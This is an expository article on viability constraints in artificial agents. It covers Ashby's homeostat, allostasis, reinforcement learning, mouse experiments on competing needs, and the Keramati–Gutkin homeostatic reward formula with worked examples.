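# Viability constraints and priority trade-offs in artificial agents

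## What does it mean for an artificial agent to have needs?

A viability constraint is a limit on an internal quantity, such as stored energy or body temperature, that an agent must stay within to keep functioning. Animals live under several such constraints at once. A trip to find food uses up water, and the shade that cools the body may contain no food, so an animal must repeatedly decide which need to address first and how far to let the others worsen. Artificial agents (programs or robots that sense their surroundings and choose actions) can face the same problem. A mobile robot must recharge its battery and keep its motors from overheating, and it cannot always do both in the same place. Saying that such a machine has needs means only that it stops working outside certain limits, and leaves open whether it feels anything.

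### Essential variables and the homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave this idea an exact form in *Design for a Brain* (1952), where he looked for an objective difference between a live animal and a dead one. He noted that cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, whereas a fall in systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 is quickly fatal. He called quantities like blood pressure essential variables. They are closely linked to survival and to one another, so a marked change in one eventually leads to marked changes in the others. By Ashby's definition, an animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within given limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there.

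Blood glucose was one of Ashby's examples. Its concentration should not fall below about 0.06 per cent or rise above about 0.18 per cent. When it falls to about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. A falling level also stimulates the appetite, so part of the regulation depends on the animal's behaviour in the outside world. Ashby saw internal regulation and regulation through behaviour as continuous. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a way down to the river, but both are correcting the same variable.

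Much of this machinery is inborn, but Ashby wanted to explain the part that is learned, such as how a kitten that at first walks into the fire, or tries to stalk it, comes to sit at a comfortable distance. To test his answer, he built a machine called the homeostat, which he completed in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the angles of the magnets represented essential variables. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its own magnet's deviation from the centre. These currents turned the other magnets, which changed the currents their units sent. The direction and strength of the connections determined whether the system settled or became unstable.

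When a magnet in Ashby's homeostat swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved to its next position, which replaced that unit's connection values with new ones. Ashby took these values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches had 25 positions each, giving 390,625 combinations. A switch kept stepping, once every two or three seconds, until its magnet came back within bounds. In one run Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed it again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he thought of only after building the machine. The homeostat still reached a stable setting, but it became unstable when he removed the fibre, because the new setting depended on it.

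Ashby credited the homeostat with "rudimentary" learning because its behaviour after an upset was better adapted than before. But he wrote that each new trial in this type of search is no better than the last, "but only different". The machine kept a setting that worked but did not use information from those that failed, so it did not improve gradually. If it adapted to a second environment and then returned to the first, it had to search from scratch. Ashby also calculated how badly the method scales. If a setting has one chance in ten of suiting any given environment, and finding one that suits a single environment takes a second on average, then finding one that suits three takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. It is fairer to describe the homeostat as a random search with a good stopping rule, which Ashby supplied.

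### Set points, interoception and allostasis

A *viability variable* is an internal quantity that must stay within limits for the agent to keep functioning. Ashby called it an essential variable, and the everyday word for it is "need". The *set point* of a viability variable is the value at which the agent has neither too little nor too much of it. The agent's internal state is the list of its viability variables' current values, and the *viability region* is the set of internal states in which no variable has crossed its lethal limit.

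An agent inside the viability region is alive, but it may already be too far from water to get there in time. The viability kernel is the narrower set of states from which some course of action keeps the agent inside the region indefinitely.

Usage varies a little between authors. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) reserve "need" for the deviation of the internal state from its set point and use "drive" for a single number that measures the deviation of all the variables together.

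To regulate its internal state, an agent also needs some way of sensing it. *Interoception* is the agent's sensing of its own viability variables. Mammals have a large apparatus for this. The review *The Coding Logic of Interoception* describes mechanical, chemical and thermal signals from blood vessels, bone, body fluids and other sources. A robot may have only a battery gauge and a thermometer. A variable can be essential even when the agent cannot sense it. Ashby describes a girl of seven, otherwise healthy, who could feel no pain. Her mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. The girl's body could withstand no more heat than any other child's, but the part of her that chose what to do received no signal that she was nearing the limit.

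*Homeostasis* is the maintenance of viability variables within their limits despite disturbance. The neuroscientist Peter Sterling has long objected that bodies mostly do not work like a thermostat, the usual picture of homeostasis, in which a drop in temperature turns on the heating. In *Predictive regulation and human design*, Sterling (2018) argues that waiting for an error and then correcting it wastes resources, and that brains instead predict what the body will require and act beforehand, which he calls *allostasis*. *Stratodynamics* lists several examples, including the hormone cortisol, which rises before waking, and insulin, whose release can begin at the sight or smell of food, before any glucose from the meal has entered the blood.

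Researchers disagree about whether allostasis deserves a separate name. According to *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*, critics say that Sterling caricatured earlier physiologists, who knew that internal variables are not constant, and some doubt that the new term adds anything. Few dispute that brains anticipate, and some researchers just use the terms "reactive" and "predictive" homeostasis. For artificial agents, allostasis is useful in a narrow sense, as regulation that acts on a predicted disturbance before it happens.

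This sort of anticipation can require an agent to move away from its set points for a while. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* gives the example of an animal that expects to meet an enemy and changes its hormones and circulation in advance to prepare to fight or run. A designer could produce such behaviour by letting the set point change with circumstances. But Yoshida and colleagues observe that an agent with fixed set points may come to behave in the same way if it has learned to predict the results of its actions.

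### Reinforcement learning

Most attempts to build artificial agents that learn to regulate their own needs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an uncertain environment, receives numerical scores as it goes, and tries to maximize their total. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

At each time step, the agent is in some *state* and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state or, if the agent can vary its choice, a probability to each action in every state.

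A good policy has to look beyond the next reward, because an action that costs something now may pay later. The usual quantity to maximise is therefore a discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after r₁ adds only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the sum. A low discount factor makes an agent short-sighted, which matters when the danger is running out of a resource many steps from now.

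The *value* of a state under a given policy is the average of G over everything that could happen if the agent starts there and follows the policy. The *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the same average for an agent that starts in state s, takes action a first, and then follows the policy. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy would not need to plan further, because it could take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

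The agent does not know these numbers at the start and has to estimate them from experience. One common method, Q-learning, adjusts an estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate, based on r and s′, and the agent's previous estimate. The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in one update. A poor outcome lowers the estimate for the action that led to it, and over repeated visits, a distant reward also changes the estimates for the states that precede it. This is the main difference from the homeostat, which kept no record of failed settings.

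The theory assumes that the problem is a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, the rewards and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. If the state records only an agent's location, a thirsty agent and a hungry agent at the same spot are in the same state, and no policy based on that state can send them different ways. The state therefore has to include the viability variables. Yoshida and colleagues accordingly divide the state into an external part, the agent's situation in the world, and an internal part. Actions mainly affect the external part and change the internal part only indirectly, by taking the agent to places where it can eat or drink.

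Standard reinforcement learning theory does not specify what should earn a reward. The same paper points out that the designer decides this in advance. The learning method then uses that choice, whether or not it is sensible.

### A world with food and water

A very small example shows most of the difficulties. An agent lives on a line with food at one end and water at the other, d steps away. At each time step, its energy and water each fall by 1, whether it moves one place left or right or stays where it is. Being at the food restores its energy to the capacity C, and being at the water restores its water to C. If either store falls below 0, the agent dies.

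Let d = 4 and C = 10. An agent that leaves the food with both stores full and walks straight to the water arrives with 6 units of each, then refills its water to 10. Five positions and eleven possible levels for each store give 605 combinations of position, energy and water in which the agent is alive. The refilling rule excludes some of these; for example, an agent at the food always has full energy.

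The example helps to distinguish a limit, a preference for being near the set point, and a priority between needs, which are easy to confuse. The rules of this world contain only limits. An agent can survive with its stores at zero, but it dies if any store falls below zero. These rules separate living states from dead ones, but they don't distinguish between an agent with 9 units of energy and an agent with 1.

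A preference for being near the set point ranks states as better or worse. If a designer puts the set point of each store at 10, then 9 units are better than 5, and 5 are better than 1. But a preference alone doesn't rule out any state. A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any shortfall that has a finite penalty, even a fatal one.

The limits and set points don't determine how the two needs compare. That depends on the agent's priority, which is how much an improvement in one need is worth relative to the others in the present state. Suppose two agents each have 3 units of energy and 6 of water, with the same limits and set points. One gives equal weight to every missing unit of energy or water. The other gives more weight to whichever store is lower, so it would trade some water for a smaller amount of energy. The two agents may well move in opposite directions, and the rules of their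 world don't make either priority wrong unless it leads to the agent's death.

Ashby listed six things his method required in advance, including the choice of essential variables and trigger points set so that the system reacts before a variable reaches its lethal limit. He left only the connections to chance. The food-and-water world also needs further specification, because its rules define the states, actions and transitions of a Markov decision process but no reward, set point or priority. Which parts of such regulation can an agent learn, and which must its designer supply?

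## How do animals decide which need comes first?

In the food-and-water world, an agent may put either need first as long as it survives. Evolutionary biologists apply a stricter standard. In 1986 the mathematician John McNamara and the biologist Alasdair Houston argued that explaining behaviour by its evolutionary advantage requires a "common currency" for the gains and losses from different actions. Their currency is the number of offspring an animal can be expected to have in the rest of its life. The value of food or water in this currency is how much it improves the animal's prospects of surviving and breeding, which depends on the animal's present state.

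### A common currency

Let V(x, t) be the largest expected number of future offspring for an animal in internal state x at time t. The value of an action is the average of V over the states that might follow it, with death counted as zero, plus any offspring born in the meantime. This is a Q-value with offspring as the reward. It needs no discount factor, because the risk of dying first already lowers the value of distant offspring. The best action has the highest value, and choosing any other action reduces the expected number of offspring by the difference.

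Suppose an animal in the food-and-water world stands halfway between the two, with 3 units of energy and 6 of water. If it goes to the water, it arrives with 1 unit of energy and dies on the way back to the food. If it goes to the food, it arrives with 4 units of water, just enough to walk the four steps to the water. Going to the food therefore has the higher value in the currency. With 6 units of each, the animal could survive either way.

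No animal could do this calculation in full. The zoologists Richard Sibly and David McFarland worked out simpler rules in the 1970s. They let the cost of a deficit grow with its square, because the risk of death climbs faster as a store runs down. For a food deficit f and a water deficit w,

cost = f² + w²

If eating reduces the food deficit f at rate a, it lowers the cost at rate 2af. If drinking reduces the water deficit w at rate b, it lowers the cost at rate 2bw. At any moment, the animal lowers the cost fastest by choosing the activity with the larger product of deficit and rate. An animal missing 6 units of food and 4 of water should eat if both come equally fast. If food comes at half the speed of water, the animal should drink, because 6 × 0.5 is 3, which is less than 4.

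An animal that follows this rule strictly runs into trouble once the two products are equal. A mouthful of food makes drinking the better choice, and a sip of water makes eating better again. If the food and water are some distance apart, the animal spends its time walking between them. *Dithering* is switching between needs so often that none is served efficiently. An agent in the food-and-water world that kept turning back halfway would die without reaching either one. Some formal models prevent dithering by letting an active drive inhibit the others.

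McNamara and Houston's argument is about what natural selection favours, and it doesn't require an animal to represent its expected number of offspring. The philosopher Spurrett compares it with a similar-sounding claim that needs separate evidence, that the brain must represent all competing resources on a single dimension. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, proposed that animals and people rank conflicting needs by pleasure. But he measured an animal's pleasure by its choices, which pleasure was meant to explain.

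An animal that ranked everything on one scale would also choose consistently, so if it preferred A to B and B to C, it would prefer A to C. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that both people and animals break this rule, although the monkeys in the study were more consistent when hungry. The common currency is best treated as a standard that animals' behaviour meets only roughly.

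### Hungry and thirsty mice

Philosophers since Aristotle have asked whether an equally hungry and thirsty creature, placed midway between food and water, would ever move. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave mice this choice hundreds of times in a row. They kept 15 mice short of food and water, held each mouse's head still, and put two spouts at equal distances from its mouth, one for water and one for liquid food. The food was salted so that it would do little to quench thirst. On two-thirds of trials, an odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick decided which it got. On the rest, a different odour signalled that neither was available. The session continued until the mouse had eaten and drunk enough.

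Richman and colleagues found that the mice took the same reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. The lengths of these runs fitted a constant chance of switching of about 6 per cent per choice, which implies an average run of about 16 choices. This behaviour matched none of the three strategies the researchers considered: satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, serving the greater need until the two were level and then alternating regularly, or choosing at random.

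Mice chose water more often when they were thirstier, but the previous choice predicted the next one better than the balance of needs did. The researchers defined a mouse's thirst at any moment as the amount of water it went on to collect before it stopped, so they were comparing choices with later choices and did not directly measure the mouse's blood or energy stores. Saving effort can't explain why mice repeated the same choice in bouts, because a mouse with both spouts within reach of its tongue loses nothing by switching. Mice that had to run across a chamber for each drop, passing the midpoint every time, also chose in bouts.

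In seven of the mice, Richman and colleagues recorded from 1,536 channels at once, on four probes that ran through the cortex, striatum, thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain. In the second before each odour, when the mouse could not know whether a choice was coming, about 20 per cent of the neurons carried information about which reward it would choose next. The combined activity of all the recorded neurons predicted the choice with high accuracy, but less reliably just before a switch. If the activity had only reflected the last reward, the prediction should not have become less reliable at those moments.

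The researchers also created thirst artificially. They took mice that were hungry but not thirsty and used light, for ten seconds at a time, to activate neurons that normally respond when the blood becomes too concentrated. The mice sometimes switched from food to water and sometimes carried on eating. The choices of water continued for at least ten seconds after the light went off. In a separate test with no spouts or odours, the same stimulation moved brain activity, on average, towards the pattern that preceded choices of water. Each experiment used only two mice, though with more than 60 stimulations.

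To explain these results, Richman and colleagues modelled the animal's current goal as a point that drifts across a landscape with a food well and a water well. Hunger sets the depth of one well and thirst the depth of the other. The point moves according to

velocity = g × (downhill slope) + n × (random noise)

where g and n set the strength of each influence. While the point is in the food well, the mouse chooses food. Each drop of food makes that well shallower, but the mouse switches only when the noise carries the point over the ridge between the wells. A change in thirst therefore changes the odds of a switch without forcing one. If n is too large relative to g, the model switches constantly, and if n is too small, it gets stuck in one well.

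The researchers fitted three numbers in the model to the mice's choices, so it is not surprising that the simulated bouts resemble the real ones. A better test is the model's prediction that, if noise alone can move the point, a mouse that waits longer between choices should be more likely to switch, even though its needs have not changed. The mice behaved this way, although the fit was moderate.

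Richman and colleagues found no single brain region that controlled switching, but they sampled only a small fraction of the brain. Some small groups of neurons can change the order in which an animal serves its needs, and Dunning, Lopez and colleagues (2024) identified one in hungry mice in *The parasubthalamic nucleus refeeding ensemble delays feeding initiation and hastens water drinking*. According to the overview *Balancing acts*, how the brain arbitrates between needs in general is still "a fundamental challenge".

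### Hunger against mating and danger

Food and water were equally easy to get in Richman's experiment, and neither choice carried any risk. Other researchers have changed what is available or made eating dangerous. Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019), in *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, put a receptive female into a male mouse's home cage for 20 minutes. They tested 16 males when fed and after 18 and 48 hours without food. Hungrier males spent less time pursuing and mounting the female when there was food in the cage, but hunger made little difference when there was none.

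Hunger took time away from mating only when the male could use that time to eat, so it did not simply suppress the sex drive. Males also ate less when the female was there, at every level of hunger, and made up for it after she had gone. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that may contribute. AgRP neurons, a group in the hypothalamus that is active during hunger, amplify the brain's dopamine response to food and reduce its response to other rewards. They do this by lifting inhibition of dopamine neurons, not by driving dopamine release directly.

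Danger makes the choice harder, because a mouse that stops to eat may be caught by a predator. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) trained mice to leave a shelter and collect liquid food at the far end of an arena. They then added a "monster" that could not reach the mice but charged noisily when one crossed an invisible line. The nine hungry mice started sooner and collected significantly more food than the eight sated mice, which almost stopped collecting it.

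Appetite explains part of this difference, since hungry mice had also collected more food before the monster arrived. But the length of their trips suggests that hunger also changed how they responded to the monster. Hungry and sated mice stayed in the arena equally long on each trip without the monster, but when it was present, the sated mice cut their trips short and stayed out for significantly less time than the hungry mice. In *A Selective Cortico‐Limbic Network Organizes Behavior During Reward Seeking Under Threat*, thirsty rats also tended to take more risks than sated ones, but with six animals in each group, none of the differences was statistically significant.

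Fear can delay eating even in hungry animals. In *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026) taught mice to associate a tone with electric shocks, withheld food for 24 hours, and played the tone when each mouse took its first bite of a pellet. These mice took longer to resume eating than mice that had not learned the association. Most of the difference in eating occurred in the first two minutes of a seven-minute test, although the tone kept sounding. The mice's energy reserves could hardly have changed in that time, so their priority must have shifted because the tone frightened them less. When the researchers inhibited POMC neurons, which normally reduce eating, the mice returned to the food sooner.

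### Six signatures of regulating competing needs

The common currency and these experiments suggest six signatures to look for in an artificial agent. An observer can test for each by changing the agent's internal state or surroundings and recording what it does. Animals fail some of these tests, so an artificial agent should not be expected to pass them all.

An agent's priorities should change with its internal state. This can be tested by keeping its surroundings and options the same, varying only its internal stores, and seeing whether it chooses differently. Many animals do. *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* reports that even fruit flies have no fixed order of needs, and alternate between these three activities according to circumstances. The effect of a need can also be graded. In *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced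 anxiolytic effects*, mice were less anxious after 24 hours without food than after 12. People can fail this test badly. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* links that illness to a failure to recognise hunger and nutritional need.

An agent's priorities should depend on how close it is to danger, and not only on the size of each deficit. In an animal, the two usually increase together, which makes them hard to separate, but they are easy to separate in the food-and-water world. Suppose an agent has 5 units of each store, and the lethal limit for water is raised from 0 to 3. Both stores are still 5 units short of full, but water is now 2 units from its limit and energy is 5, so the agent should turn to water sooner. Animals have to rely on internal signals of danger, which can be wrong. When Burnett and colleagues activated the AgRP neurons of well-fed males with food in the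 cage, the males were in no danger of starving, yet they spent even less time mating than they had after 48 hours without food.

It should also *weigh how available each resource is and how hard or risky it is to get*. To test this, the tester keeps the agent's stores constant and changes the distance, supply or risk. *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* follows this design. The mice were not short of water, the rewards ranged from nothing to sugar solution, and the looming shadow overhead was weak or strong. Wild larks show a similar trade-off in the heat. According to *Mechanistic insights into avian and chiropteran thermal risk exposure*, species that drink keep foraging in direct sun, whereas species that don't drink move to cooler spots and risk finding less food. This compares species, which may differ in other ways too.

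Starlings can misjudge which food source is better. They preferred one that had fed them when they were short of food, even when it made them wait longer than the alternative did. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) discusses this result and similar ones in fish and locusts. McNamara and two colleagues have argued that natural selection could produce such a preference, so it may be a side effect of a rule that usually works.

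The agent should also *persist long enough to avoid dithering*. One can test this by starting it with balanced needs between two sources, then moving the sources further apart. Its bouts should lengthen as the distance grows, but never so much that the neglected store runs out. Animals seem to err on the side of persistence. Richman's mice kept to their bouts even when switching carried no penalty. The biologist Peter Nonacs surveyed 26 studies of animals feeding in patches and found that they rather consistently stayed longer than the marginal value theorem predicts. The theorem assumes that an animal maximises only its net rate of energy intake. Nonacs suspected that this assumption was too simple, and simulated foragers that also took account of their physiological state and the risk of predators. Some of the animals' apparent error may therefore come from the theorem's assumption.

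*Acting before a predicted shortage* is harder to establish, because an early response may involve no learned prediction. *Disparity in the regulation and prevention of water versus sodium imbalance* describes how a dry throat triggers drinking in amphibious fish before the body has a measurable shortage of water. The fish needs only an inborn response to dryness to do this. A better test is to sound a signal each time before removing the water, see whether the agent starts to drink at the signal while its store is still nearly full, and then change the signal. An agent that has learned to predict the shortage should come to respond to the new signal. Animals do not always act early; human thirst, for example, normally begins after blood plasma concentration has risen by 1 or 2 per cent.

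Finally, an agent should *cope with new combinations of needs*. A designer can train it when it is only hungry or only thirsty, then test it when it is both. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* describes the reverse procedure. Eleven mice that were short of both food and water learned that one tone signalled food and another water, and the researchers then tested them when they were short of only one. *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value* explains that a need controls an animal's choice of a new food or drink only after the animal has experienced the benefit of consuming it in that state. An animal that has tasted a drink only when hungry may not look for it the first time it is thirsty. For a fair comparison, an artificial agent should also have been able to try each resource under the need it satisfies, so that only the combination is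 new.

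## How can a reward be computed from internal needs?

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning* computes the reward from the agent's internal needs. A meal earns a large reward when the agent is very hungry, a small one when it is slightly hungry, and a negative one when it is already full. The agent's priorities therefore change with its internal state, as an animal's do. If every meal and every drink earned a fixed reward instead, a full agent would gain as much from eating as a starving one.

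The idea comes from the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in 1943 that food and water are rewarding because they reduce a bodily need. In 2011, Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, turned Hull's theory into a formula that a learning agent can use. They cite earlier work by Hugues Bersini, who in 1994 punished a simulated agent whenever its internal state left a permitted zone, and by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto, who in 2006 based an agent's reward on differences in drive. Keramati and Gutkin added a general formula for drive and a proof that an agent maximising the reward they defined also regulates its internal state. Their 2014 paper, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, added simulations and set out the proof in full.

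### From needs to drive, and from drive to reward

Let x₁ be the distance of the first viability variable from its set point, x₂ the distance of the second, and so on. Keramati and Gutkin define drive as

D = (x₁ⁿ + x₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each deviation is raised to the power n, and drive is the m-th root of the total. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

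If n and m are both 2, drive is the Euclidean distance from the set points. An agent with a hunger of 3 and a thirst of 4 has a drive of 5. If it eats until it is full, its drive falls to 4 and it receives a reward of 1. If it drinks until its thirst is gone, its drive falls to 3 and it receives a reward of 2. If it eats when both stores are already at their set points, its drive rises and the reward is negative.

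The published 2014 article wrongly gives the Euclidean case as m = n = 1, which is the plain sum of the deviations, and one of its inequalities has the wrong sign. Both are correct in the 2011 paper. Yoshida and colleagues swap n and m.

### How the exponents set priorities

Keramati and Gutkin recommend exponents with n > m > 1. The table below shows the rewards the formula gives for n = 4 and m = 3.

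| Hunger and thirst before | Change | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | hunger falls to 5 | 21.54 | 8.55 | 12.99 |
| 10 and 10 | hunger falls to 5 | 27.14 | 21.98 | 5.16 |
| 10 and 4 | hunger falls to 8 | 21.73 | 16.33 | 5.40 |
| 10 and 4 | thirst falls to 2 | 21.73 | 21.56 | 0.17 |

The reward for the same meal is about 13.0 when the agent is not thirsty and about 5.2 when it is very thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin call this the inhibitory effect of an irrelevant drive. It occurs when m is greater than 1, because the root then increases more slowly as the total grows, so a meal reduces the drive by less when thirst is large. With m = 1 there is no root, and the reward for a meal does not depend on thirst. Sibly and McFarland's cost, f² + w², is the drive function with n = 2 and m = 1, so it does not have this effect.

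In the last two rows, the agent is hungrier than it is thirsty, and removing 2 units of hunger gives it about 32 times as much reward as removing 2 units of thirst. This priority comes from n. For very small improvements, the ratio of the two rewards is (10/4)ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 15.6 when n = 4, 2.5 when n = 2, and 1 when n = 1. The exponent m does not appear in this ratio. Taking a root of two totals cannot change which is larger, so m never affects which of two immediate changes gives more reward. However, m matters when the agent compares a meal with something outside the drive function, such as the effort of walking to it, or adds up rewards over time.

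The relation between n and m determines how reward depends on the size of a single need. If hunger is the agent's only unmet need, drive is hunger to the power n/m. With n = 4 and m = 3, reducing hunger from 10 to 5 gives a reward of 13.0, and reducing it from 5 to 0 gives 8.5. If n and m are equal, each reduction gives 5, so food is no more rewarding when the agent is hungrier. The Euclidean version, where n and m are equal, therefore does not satisfy Keramati and Gutkin's condition.

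They chose the condition to reproduce four findings about animals: rats work harder for larger amounts of food, they work harder when they have been deprived of food for longer, one need can suppress another, and animals often avoid risk. Reproducing these findings is therefore only weak evidence for the formula. Some of the evidence also has other possible explanations. For example, the researchers cite hunger suppressing sexual behaviour as a case of one need suppressing another, but Burnett's hungry male mice mated less only when there was food in the cage. The mice may have mated less because hunger lowered the value of mating (m > 1) or only because it raised the value of eating (m = 1).

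Like Sibly and McFarland's rule, the formula favours alternating between equal needs when switching carries no penalty, so it does not explain the long bouts of Richman's mice.

### Why maximising this reward regulates the internal state

Let D₀ be the agent's drive at the start, D₁ its drive after one step, and so on. The discounted sum of its rewards is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

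Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for example, is subtracted once and then added back after multiplication by γ. Collecting the terms gives

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is less than 1. The policy that earns the most reward therefore has the smallest discounted sum of future drive. Keramati and Gutkin proved this for agents that end at their set points. The version above covers an agent that lives indefinitely, as long as its drive stays bounded. Neither version depends on the exponents.

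If γ = 1, the second term disappears, and the rewards over T steps sum to D₀ − D_T, the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent that nearly starves and then recovers receives the same total reward as one that never let its stores run low, provided both finish in the same internal state. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk over hills in which every climb is cancelled by a descent.

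They conclude that discounting is necessary for physiological stability and offer this as an explanation of why animals discount future rewards. The mathematics supports this conclusion only when the reward is the difference between successive values of the drive, because the undiscounted sum of those rewards doesn't distinguish near-starvation from steady eating. An agent that minimised the undiscounted sum of the drive itself over a fixed period could distinguish them.

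The exact equivalence also depends on exponential discounting, in which each step multiplies the weight by the same γ. Keramati and Gutkin write that their results hold for other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic. Under these forms, the agent still does better by reducing its drive early, but the weights on its future drives no longer match the weights on its rewards.

Yoshida and colleagues point out a connection with *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that a certain kind of extra reward never changes which policy is best. Writing D for the drive before an action and D′ for the drive after it, the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

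D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The first part has the form that Ng's result requires, and the second is a penalty proportional to the agent's current drive. For an agent that lives indefinitely, the best policy is therefore the same as with the penalty alone. The first part makes learning easier, because the agent finds out at once whether its last action helped.

The proof describes the best policy but doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it. The agent has to learn how good each action is for every combination of surroundings and needs. Keramati and Gutkin concede that the number of combinations makes this "rather impossible in practice" unless the agent can generalise from one state to another. Later researchers have tried to do this with neural networks.

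When an agent suddenly becomes thirsty, it can recalculate the rewards if it has learned what each action leads to, but if it has stored only Q-values learned while hungry, it has no record of which actions lead to water. For that case, Keramati and Gutkin suggest multiplying all the stored values by the ratio of the new drive to the old. If drive has risen, the agent then pursues both food and water more vigorously, even if only its thirst has increased. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why hunger seems to energise an animal's habits in general, including those that do not produce food.

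### How death is scored

The equivalence changes slightly when an agent can die. Suppose its life ends at step T and it receives no rewards afterwards. Then

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_(T−1)) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

The last term is the penalty for death, and it equals what the agent would have lost by living forever with its drive fixed at D_T.

Rewarding an agent for reducing its drive D has an advantage over the simpler method of giving it a reward of −D at every step, which can make dying the better choice. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent has a drive of 20. It can either die at the next step with a drive of 25, or drink and then live on with a steady drive of 8. With a reward of −D per step, dying gives −25 once, while living gives −8 at every step, which adds up to −80 after discounting, so the agent does better to die. With the drive-reduction reward, the agent does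 better to live, because dying gives 20 − 25 = −5, while living gives 20 − 8 = 12 and then zero at every later step.

These two rewards rank all policies in the same order for an agent that never dies. A designer who has tested them only in a world without death could therefore switch from one to the other without noticing a difference until agents started dying early.

Even the drive-reduction reward includes no special penalty for death. For example, an agent in the food-and-water world might have full energy but be running out of water. If both set points are 10, n = 4 and m = 3, its drive rises by 2.8 when its water falls from 1 to 0, which it survives, and by 2.9 when its water falls from 0 to −1, which kills it. The two increases are similar because the drive function is smooth and does not depend on where the lethal limit lies.

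Raising the limit makes the problem clearer. If the agent dies as soon as its water falls below 3, it should be more careful about water. But it now dies with a water deviation of 8 instead of 11, so its final drive is 16.0 instead of 24.5, and death is penalized less. The agent still does better to survive if it can keep its future drive below 16, but an agent in a harsh environment, with several needs that it can never fully meet, may not be able to.

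A designer can add a large penalty at death or make drive rise much more steeply near the limit. The second option has some theoretical support. Keramati and Gutkin interpret drive as "surprise", the negative logarithm of the probability of finding an organism of that species in that internal state. If a state is impossible to survive, that probability is zero and the drive should be infinite. The sum-of-powers formula gives a finite drive everywhere, so on this interpretation it is wrong where the danger is greatest. Yoshida and colleagues mention a related argument by Hulme and others that the properties of drive are compatible with curves of survival probability.

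### Anticipation, risk and extreme states in simulation

Keramati and Gutkin tested whether their agents could learn to act before a disturbance. They based the test on a 1980 experiment in which Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers an animal's body temperature. The fall was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, Mansfield and Cunningham presented the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

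In the simulation, an agent saw a cue, either started a warming response or did nothing, and received ethanol an hour later in both cases. The reward was the discounted reduction in drive over the next 24 hours. Averaged over 500 agents, the warming response became steadily more common, and when no ethanol followed, the agents overheated, as the rats had. The agents learned when to use the response, but Keramati and Gutkin had supplied it and fixed its strength.

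Their 2011 paper considers how strong such a response should be. Suppose a cue predicts that an animal's temperature will drop by 4 degrees, and the animal can shiver beforehand to warm itself. If γ is just below 1, the best policy is to warm up by half the expected drop. The animal is then 2 degrees too warm before the drop and 2 degrees too cold after it. With n = 4 and m = 3, its drive is 2.5 each time, or 5.0 in total, compared with 6.3 if it waits and is 4 degrees too cold once.

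This result depends on n being greater than m. If they are equal, two deviations of 2 degrees are no better than one of 4, and discounting favours waiting. A lower discount factor also weakens anticipation. With γ = 0.9 and the same exponents as before, the best response is about 42 per cent of the expected drop. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can learn new actions for this purpose, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. They read theories of allostasis as allowing only for reflexes like shivering.

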